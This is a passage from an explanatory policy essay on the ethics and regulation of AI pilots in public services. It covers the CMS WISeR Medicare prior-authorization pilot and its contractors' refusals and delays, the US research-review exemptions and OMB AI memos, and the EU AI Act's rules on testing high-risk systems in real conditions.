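Cantwell is a Democrat who opposes the pilot, and the hospitals lose income when a contractor refuses a treatment. The survey covered only Washington and had no comparison group. It is reasonable evidence of long delays there in early 2026, because CMS's own records also suggest them, but it cannot show how common such delays were in other states.

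Those records became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026. EFF (2026) released about 1,000 pages in September. One request had waited 83 days for an answer. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved.

High refusal rates do not prove that the refusals were wrong. CMS chose treatments it thought doctors overused, and contractors can refuse requests with incomplete paperwork, which were probably common while doctors were learning the rules. But a refusal for missing paperwork delays treatment for patients who need it.

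In October, EFF obtained letters in which CMS had challenged four of the six contractors. Hanson (2026) reported the letters' contents in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| Contractor and state | What CMS raised in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | The online portal was not working by an extended deadline |
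| Zyter, Arizona | The company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and patterns of refusals "raise questions" |

Genzeon took full responsibility and told CMS it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter said that it had joined late and that its problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. CMS later required Virtix to submit a plan for meeting the three-day limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

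The letters show that CMS was checking its contractors and pressing them to improve, but that it found basic failures only after patients had begun to depend on the system. In Arizona, it found them almost two months later.

### The case for the pilot

CMS argues that Medicare pays for many treatments that are fraudulent, wasteful or of little value to patients. It cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste. Spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and government inspectors found unusual billing and several cases of fraud. CMS says the pilot does not change what Medicare covers. A spokesperson told KFF Health News that the pilot and the government's efforts to reduce prior authorization in private insurance both aimed at "protecting patients and Medicare dollars".

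Patients can also benefit from a refusal. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy research centre, notes that prior authorization could steer people away from treatments they do not need, but warns that it could delay necessary care. The potential benefit matters under the Belmont Report because the people in the pilot are the people better reviews would protect.

The pilot's weakness is that its reviews mostly affect patients whose treatments account for little of the spending. Skin substitutes made up 83% of spending on the listed treatments in 2024, but only about 9% of the patients received them. About 86% received treatment for pain, on which spending had barely grown. KFF attributes most of the growth in spending on skin substitutes to higher prices, which prior authorization does not control. CMS expects the nationwide price cut to reduce spending on these products by nearly 90%.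 Pain patients therefore do most of the waiting under the pilot, although most of the likely savings come from the price cut.

### What arrived together

The pilot covers everyone in traditional Medicare in six states, so it should avoid the selection problems of studies that rely on volunteers. But CMS made several changes at once, any of which could have reduced treatment. Doctors had to ask permission, private companies took over the decisions, those companies could use AI, and their income depended on refusals.

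The simplest explanation is that asking permission takes staff time, with or without AI, and some doctors will stop offering a treatment if each injection requires a form and a phone call. The early months in Ohio could help test this. If Innovaccer approved every request, as it planned, any fall in treatment there during that period would have come from the paperwork, or from doctors who expected refusals. Researchers would need the dates of that period and separate figures for Ohio.

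Comparing states will not show what causes differences in refusals, because each state has one contractor. If Washington has more refusals than Texas, the cause could be Virtix's software or clinicians, Washington's doctors, or their patients' illnesses. CMS could separate the effect of AI from the others by randomly assigning medical practices within each state to reviewers who use AI or reviewers who do not. It could assign a third group to reviewers paid a flat fee, which would show how much the payment scheme affects refusals.

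The contractors could have run a useful shadow test in 2025, before any patient had to wait. They could have asked doctors for the records behind a sample of recent claims, run those records through their software and compared its recommendations with the judgement of independent specialists. Doctors would have had extra work, but patients would still have received their treatment. CMS instead kept to its launch date after Innovaccer warned that it had not had time to test its system fully with doctors and hospitals.

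### Results for different groups

Large compulsory pilots should be good for measuring subgroup error rates, since they include enough people from small groups without oversampling. If 5% of the 207,500 patients who need a listed treatment each year belong to one group, that group has about 10,000 patients. If each makes one request and contractors refuse 40%, the margin of error for the group's refusal rate is about one percentage point. The benefits office with 100 limited-English claimants could not have measured error rates nearly as precisely.

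That advantage matters little unless someone publishes the results. Published accounts of the JAMA letter and of the released records don't break down refusals, delays or lost treatment by race, disability or income. Medicare already records which patients qualify because of a disability rather than their age, so it could report results for the two groups without collecting new data.

To judge whether the software treats groups fairly, CMS would need to know how often reviewers wrongly refuse each group, which requires independent doctors to check a sample of refusals. Refusal rates alone would not be enough, because one group might have more refusals if its doctors send poorer records. The independent doctors should also check some approvals, since the system also fails a group if it approves unnecessary surgery for that group more often.

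The American Medical Association warned CMS in July 2025 that biased or outdated training data could lead to unfair patterns of refusals. The training data remain unknown, and EFF has asked for any tests of the contractors' software for accuracy, bias or invented information. Without published figures, nobody outside CMS and its contractors can rule out discrimination, though the lack of figures is not evidence of it.

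### Inclusion without a choice

WISeR avoids the usual problem with recruitment because CMS enrolled rich and poor patients alike. The Pixel contractors, by contrast, allegedly sought out homeless people because they were unlikely to complain. WISeR's patients include powerful people, who are more likely than homeless people to get a senator's attention when something goes wrong.

But the same rules burden some patients more than others. The pilot affects people who need the listed treatments, many of whom are in pain or have bedsores, diabetic foot ulcers or incontinence. They cannot decline the reviews, and the ways around them are easier for people with money or a car. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) described an Oklahoma patient who might travel to Kansas to avoid the approval process, which someone too ill to travel could not do. Moving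 to Medicare Advantage would not help much, because nearly everyone in those plans needs prior authorization for some treatments.

There is a good argument for making doctors take part. If they could opt out, those who bill for the most unnecessary treatments would be the first to leave, and the pilot would test the reviews on the doctors who least needed them. Letting patients opt out would create a similar problem, since a dishonest clinic could ask its patients to sign the form. US research rules exempt many studies of public benefit programmes, so CMS probably did not need an ethics committee's approval or patients' consent.

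When people cannot refuse to take part in a pilot, the organisation running it should bear more of the consequences of its mistakes. The simplest change would be to treat a request as approved if the contractor misses the deadline. Patients currently bear most of the consequences of a late answer, while the contractor risks a small cut in pay. With automatic approval, the contractor could not be paid for that case. Medicare would pay for some unnecessary treatment, but only when its contractor was late.

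CMS could also penalise the contractor for each wrongful refusal that doctors overturn, instead of only cancelling the payment. In the earlier example, a penalty of $150 for each of the 60 reversed refusals would turn the contractor's $6,000 gain into a position $3,000 worse off. Wrongful refusals would then lose the contractor money even if many doctors gave up, as long as enough persisted. An organisation that wants accurate decisions has little reason to pay nothing for approvals and hundreds of dollars for refusals.

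### The fight over ending it

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice announcing the pilot to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance and that the pilot was voluntary. GAO rejected both arguments in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). It found that the companies had volunteered but that doctors' participation was "largely involuntary", and that the notice in effect transferred payment decisions to companies that earn money by reducing payments. GAO did not decide whether patients had suffered, because its task was to judge the notice's potential effects.

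The finding made a quicker repeal possible. On 20 May Democrats introduced a resolution that could pass the Senate without the 60 votes usually needed to overcome a filibuster, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). On 16 July the Senate voted 46 to 50 along party lines against taking it up, according to Olsen's *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026).

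Opposition in the House was less partisan. In June its Republican-controlled Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The committee had backed a similar ban in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. The 2026 bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that kept the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. The next spending law could include a funding ban, but the president would probably veto a separate repeal bill.

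Democrats also wrote to CMS in June asking for its measures of success and for data on overturned refusals and audits, according to *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). CMS can discipline or remove a contractor, but it does not appear to have published what rate of wrongful refusals or length of delay would end the pilot. A planning document from June 2025 listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions to the pilot, all of which can be more urgent than a back injection.

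The most important missing figure is the share of refused patients who had met Medicare's rules. CMS could estimate it in a few weeks, to within about five percentage points, by having independent specialists review 400 randomly chosen refusals. Congress could ask for that review before it decides whether to fund the pilot for another year.

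## Laws that decide when a pilot counts as research

A pilot usually needs an ethics committee's approval only if the law counts it as research, and many AI pilots do not count. Risk does not explain why the team that ran the Nairobi trial of AI Consult needed this approval while CMS probably did not need it for a pilot that covers millions of Medicare patients.

### The line between research and practice

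The Belmont Report, written by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, defines practice as work designed solely to help an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as work designed to test a hypothesis and add to generalizable knowledge, usually under a written plan. A treatment does not become research just because it is new, but the Commission recommended formal research on radically new treatments at an early stage. Because research and practice often happen together, the Commission also recommended that any activity with an element of research be reviewed to protect the people involved.

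An AI pilot nearly always has an element of research, since an organisation runs one to find out whether a system works. But if the organisation only wants to know whether the system works in its own offices, its lawyers can argue that it is not seeking general knowledge.

Suppose a benefits agency wants to try a chatbot on 500 disabled claimants for six months. The chatbot asks about their condition in plain language and drafts their application. This could be a great help to someone who cannot hold a pen. But a woman with multiple sclerosis might describe one of her good days, the draft might leave out the bad ones, and the agency might then refuse her claim. The project could go by any of four names:

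- Study: a university randomly assigns claimants to the chatbot or the usual form and publishes the results. This is research.
- Quality improvement: the agency makes the same comparison, but only to improve its own service. American institutions often treat this as practice.
- Service change: the agency switches the chatbot on in one region and counts complaints. This is practice.
- Product test: a software company tries the chatbot on its own users before selling it. Outside medicine, American law seldom requires an ethics committee to approve this.

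The woman with multiple sclerosis faces the same risk under all four labels. Penda's patients in Nairobi came under two of them in one spring. Nobody asked for their separate consent to the rollout of AI Consult, but researchers did ask for it in the trial that followed.

### Whom the Common Rule covers

The main American rule on research with people is the Common Rule, which about 20 federal departments and agencies share. It covers research that one of these agencies conducts, funds or has chosen to regulate. The rule defines research as an investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", a definition McKee quotes. An institutional review board, the American name for an ethics committee, must approve the work unless an exemption applies. The board must check that researchers select participants fairly and add safeguards for people who are easy to pressure, including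 poor people.

The rule does not cover tests that a company pays for itself. The FDA's separate regulations for clinical tests of drugs and medical devices apply regardless of who pays, but they do not cover a benefits chatbot, which is not a medical device.

It is also unclear whether some people who take part in AI development count as research participants. McKee describes a debate over the status of workers paid online to label data. The checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a society for researchers who work on language and computing, distinguishes "human annotators" from "human subjects". Review practices also vary within the field. Of the papers that collected data from people, 53.6% at one large AI conference reported independent review, compared with 9.9% at another. The first conference's checklist asks about review, so part of the gap may reflect differences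 in reporting.

### The exemption for public benefit programmes

The Common Rule exempts much of the research that federal agencies do on people who receive benefits. The exemption dates from a dispute in the 1970s, when Georgia began charging some patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, part of the cost of their care. Patients sued, and in *Crane v. Mathews* (1976) a federal court stopped the project until a review board had considered it, because the federal health department's rules then covered such experiments.

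HHS changed the rules in *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects From Regulations* (1983). It argued that state and federal staff already reviewed these projects thoroughly, that another review caused cost and delay, and that review boards knew about medical and behavioural research but not about benefit levels. Most of the roughly 50 comments came from groups that represented claimants, and most opposed the change.

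The strongest objection came from a presidential commission on research ethics, which pointed out that independent review does not duplicate review by the officials who run a programme. It was most worried about experiments that cut benefits for some people while others in the same position kept theirs, and proposed that these still go to a review board. The department refused because many, if not most, of the projects could count as reducing benefits in some way. This was a poor reason, because the department was conceding that the risk the commission described was common.

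The 1983 rule included one protection. If officials decided that a project endangered participants' physical, mental or emotional well-being, they could not spend federal money on it without each participant's written consent. The current exemption omits that clause, though a separate statute on the department's funds contains a similar condition.

SSA's *Exempt research*, the Social Security Administration's copy of the rule, contains the current text. The rule exempts projects that a federal agency conducts, supports or approves in order to "study, evaluate, improve, or otherwise examine" public benefit programmes. These include studies of "procedures for obtaining benefits", a phrase that describes the chatbot almost exactly. The word "improve" is a recent addition, according to ETSU's *Exempt Category 5*, a guide for researchers at East Tennessee State University. The exemption also covers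 waivers under the section of the Social Security Act that CMS used for its Medicare pilot. The agency's only duty under the exemption is to list the project publicly before it starts.

Older guidance from HHS is narrower. It limits the exemption to projects that meet four conditions:

1. The programme delivers a public benefit or service.
2. A specific federal law authorises the project.
3. No law requires a review board to approve it.
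4. The project involves no significant physical invasion or intrusion on participants' privacy.

The fourth condition could matter for a chatbot that asks people about their incontinence or depression. The guidance also lets institutions require review even for projects that qualify for the exemption.

The University of Alabama at Birmingham tells its researchers that the exemption generally does not cover benefit programmes funded by a state or city. A university that uses a federal grant to study a city's chatbot therefore needs a review board's approval, but the Social Security Administration can run the same study on its own claimants without it. The Belmont Report listed welfare patients first among the groups that researchers might choose for convenience, but federal research on their benefits now needs less independent review than most research.

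### What federal agencies must do when they pilot AI

A second set of American rules applies to government AI whether or not a project counts as research. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the memorandum kept the Biden administration's main testing and monitoring requirements and its waiver process. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* treated the memorandum as still in force, and OMB had listed no replacement by late June 2026.

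The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI which affects people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits is high-impact, but an agency can decide in writing that a particular use is not. It might say, for example, that its chatbot only drafts the form and that a human decides the claim.

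Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions, assess its effects, and have someone in the agency who did not help build it review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system and give people a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not meet these requirements.

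Pilots are exempt from these requirements if they meet four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer must certify it and keep a central record. People must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to decide, "when possible". The agency must still follow the requirements "where practicable".

These conditions make sense for a small trial, because an agency cannot fully test a system without using it in real conditions. Letting people opt in and out also protects them more than the public benefit exemption does. But OMB does not limit how many people a pilot can include or how long it can last, and the official who judges what is practicable works for the agency that wants the pilot. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver they grant to a high-impact system, while they only have to list a pilot in their central record.

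Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that the Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement, now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI policy, including bans on particular uses. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's rules should still apply as a minimum. Tom Bowman, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule".

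### Testing in real conditions under the EU AI Act

The European Union relies less on the word "research". Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts research and testing on AI systems before they go on the market, except for tests in real conditions. Article 60 sets the terms on which developers may test stand-alone high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox, a test environment that a regulator supervises. An agency that develops its own chatbot counts as a developer.

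- Approval: the developer must send a testing plan to the national regulator. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- Time: the test may last no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The developer can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the regulator and explains why.
- Vulnerable people: the developer must appropriately protect participants who are vulnerable because of their age or disability.
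- Oversight: qualified people must supervise the test, and the developer must report serious incidents and reduce the danger at once, or suspend or end the test.
- Reversal: the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Article 61 requires consent before the test begins. The developer must explain the test's purpose, its length, any inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. People may refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason and without being disadvantaged, and they must receive a copy of their consent. Amsterdam's opt-out for Smart Check would probably not have met this standard.

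The only exception to consent is for law enforcement, where asking for it might prevent the test, for example when police test software that looks for suspects in a crowd. In such cases, neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people involved, and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

The Act treats a test as putting the system into service unless the test meets all the conditions. A developer whose test fails any condition must meet every requirement the Act sets for a launch. This draws the line better than the American approach, because a developer cannot avoid the rules by calling a project a service change.

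Article 60 does not explain what appropriate protection means, and it mentions age and disability but not poverty or immigration status. Elsewhere the Act bans AI that exploits people's "social or economic situation" in ways likely to cause serious harm, so its drafters knew that poverty could make people vulnerable. A product regulator approves the test, and other laws determine whether an ethics committee must also review it. The test is also registered in an EU database, but the public can see the entry only if the developer agrees.

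A wrong decision can be hard to reverse fully. If the chatbot's draft leads the agency to refuse a valid claim, the agency can change its decision and pay the arrears, but the claimant may already have gone three months without rent money. An agency that took the reversal condition seriously would keep paying claimants while it checked a refusal. Under EU data protection law, people may also be unable to consent freely when they deal with a public authority, and a claimant who needs money this month is a clear example.

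### Using sensitive data to find bias

To learn whether the chatbot fails deaf claimants more often, the agency has to know who is deaf. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations from processing data about health, ethnicity or religion, with limited exceptions. The 2024 version of the AI Act added an exception for developers of high-risk systems. They could process such data without consent if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They had to secure the data, restrict and record access to it, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

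In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis for detecting bias among the changes that became law. The extension is sensible because a benefits agency that buys a chatbot is often better placed than the developer to see which claimants the chatbot fails.

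Under the rule, as with oversampling, disabled people give up some privacy so that others can measure how the system treats them. The duty to delete the data limits this loss of privacy but makes later checks harder. If the supplier updates the model a year later, the agency has to find out again which claimants are deaf.

### When the EU rules apply

Parliament adopted the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). They came into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Their largest effect was to postpone the main duties for high-risk AI, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the new dates.

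| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 60 and 61, on tests in real conditions | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that judge benefit claims | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2028 |

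The delay weakens Article 60 for now. A test that breaks the article's conditions counts as a launch, but until December 2027 a launch triggers few of the high-risk duties. A developer could therefore skip the approval and the consent forms, call the project a launch and face few consequences under the Act, though data protection law would still apply.

### One chatbot under each set of rules

The rules for the benefits chatbot depend on who runs the pilot and, in the EU, on what the chatbot does. The AI Act classifies as high-risk systems used to assess people's eligibility for public benefits. A chatbot that only explains questions and drafts answers is probably not one of them, but it becomes one if it also flags weak-looking claims to the agency.

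| Who runs the pilot | Who must approve it | What claimants can expect |
|---|---|---|
| US software company, with its own money | Nobody | Whatever the company's terms offer |
| US state agency, without federal money or approval | Nobody, under the federal rules above | Whatever state law requires |
| US Social Security Administration | Its own chief AI officer, if it treats the chatbot as high-impact | A chance to opt in or out, when possible |
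| US university studying a city programme with a federal grant | A review board | Consent, unless the board waives it |
| EU agency, chatbot only drafts answers | Nobody, under the AI Act | Notice that they are talking to a chatbot |
| EU agency, chatbot also judges eligibility | The national regulator, which can approve by silence | Documented consent, and the right to leave |

The university faces the strictest American rules, although it may be the most careful of the four and has no power over anyone's benefits. Even under those rules, the review board can waive consent when a state or local government runs or approves a project on its own benefits and the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.

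### How unequal rules invite evasion

Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, argues that nothing justifies regulating some tests and not others. He is unconvinced that the unregulated tests are less risky, take place in different conditions or have different goals, since both kinds of test can be dangerous, happen in public and serve commercial or social ends. He is less sure about professional duties, because scientists have accepted obligations that company engineers have not. But he objects to placing the heaviest demands on whichever profession is most willing to accept them.

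Mollen also argues that organisations can exploit the gap. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook changed how many positive and negative posts some users saw, to find out whether this affected what they wrote. The users did not know, and the company did not seek ethics review. Cornell University researchers worked on the results, and their review board decided it did not need to review the study because Facebook had already collected the data. Mollen does not accuse the researchers of planning this, but he says others could do it deliberately. A university that wanted to avoid a long review of the benefits chatbot could let the software company run the pilot and then ask for the records.

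Relabelling can have the same effect within government. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reported that in August 2026 the US government's personnel office said AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. OMB presumes that AI used to decide on hiring is high-impact. The two positions are compatible if a person really makes the decision, but the amount of testing then depends on the hiring agency's own judgement of the AI's role.

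Mollen acknowledges that equal rules could be achieved by loosening the rules for universities, though he prefers tightening them for companies. He also accepts that there is little evidence that research ethics rules make participants safer. This is the weakest point in the case for extending them, because a rule that does not protect people is not worth the burden, even if it applies equally to everyone.

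### The cost of reviewing everything

Critics of wider review reply that organisations change their services constantly and need no permission to leave them unchanged. If every change needed a committee's approval, they argue, staff would try fewer improvements and untested old practices would stay in place. Health officials made a version of this argument in 1983.

A case from American hospitals supports the critics. Intensive care units in Michigan adopted a short checklist for inserting catheters, tubes that carry drugs into a patient's veins, and recorded their infection rates. Infections fell by up to two-thirds. In 2007 the federal office that oversees research ethics found that the project had needed proper ethics review, because the hospitals were collecting data to learn whether the checklist worked. In early 2008, after public criticism, the office allowed the work to continue.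 The hospitals would not have needed approval to keep inserting catheters without the checklist, or to use the checklist without counting infections.

Review can therefore lead to deaths or waste money, but so can skipping it. Suppose the benefits agency handles 1,000 claims a month from disabled people and wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the chatbot would reduce that to 8%, a three-month review would cause 60 extra wrongful refusals. If the chatbot would raise it to 12%, a review that stopped it would prevent 20 wrongful refusals every month. A committee is unlikely to be able to tell from a proposal which would happen. Only a test can show that, preferably a shadow test on old claims.

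A committee is better able to judge questions that do not depend on the error rate, such as whether a claimant can still use the old form, whether anyone checks a refusal before payments stop, and whether the agency has said what result would end the pilot. It can do this in days if the organisation has prepared answers.

The presidential commission's 1982 proposal is still a good basis for deciding which pilots need that scrutiny. It would have kept independent review for projects that could reduce what people receive. Applied to AI, this would cover a chatbot whose mistakes can stop someone's benefits, whoever runs it and whatever they call it, but not a clearer font on the form. One objection is that most projects would qualify, but this matters less if the review is short. OMB could start by requiring, for every high-impact pilot, the independent internal review that OMB already requires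 before full use. A reviewer inside the agency is less independent than an ethics committee, but would at least not have built the system.
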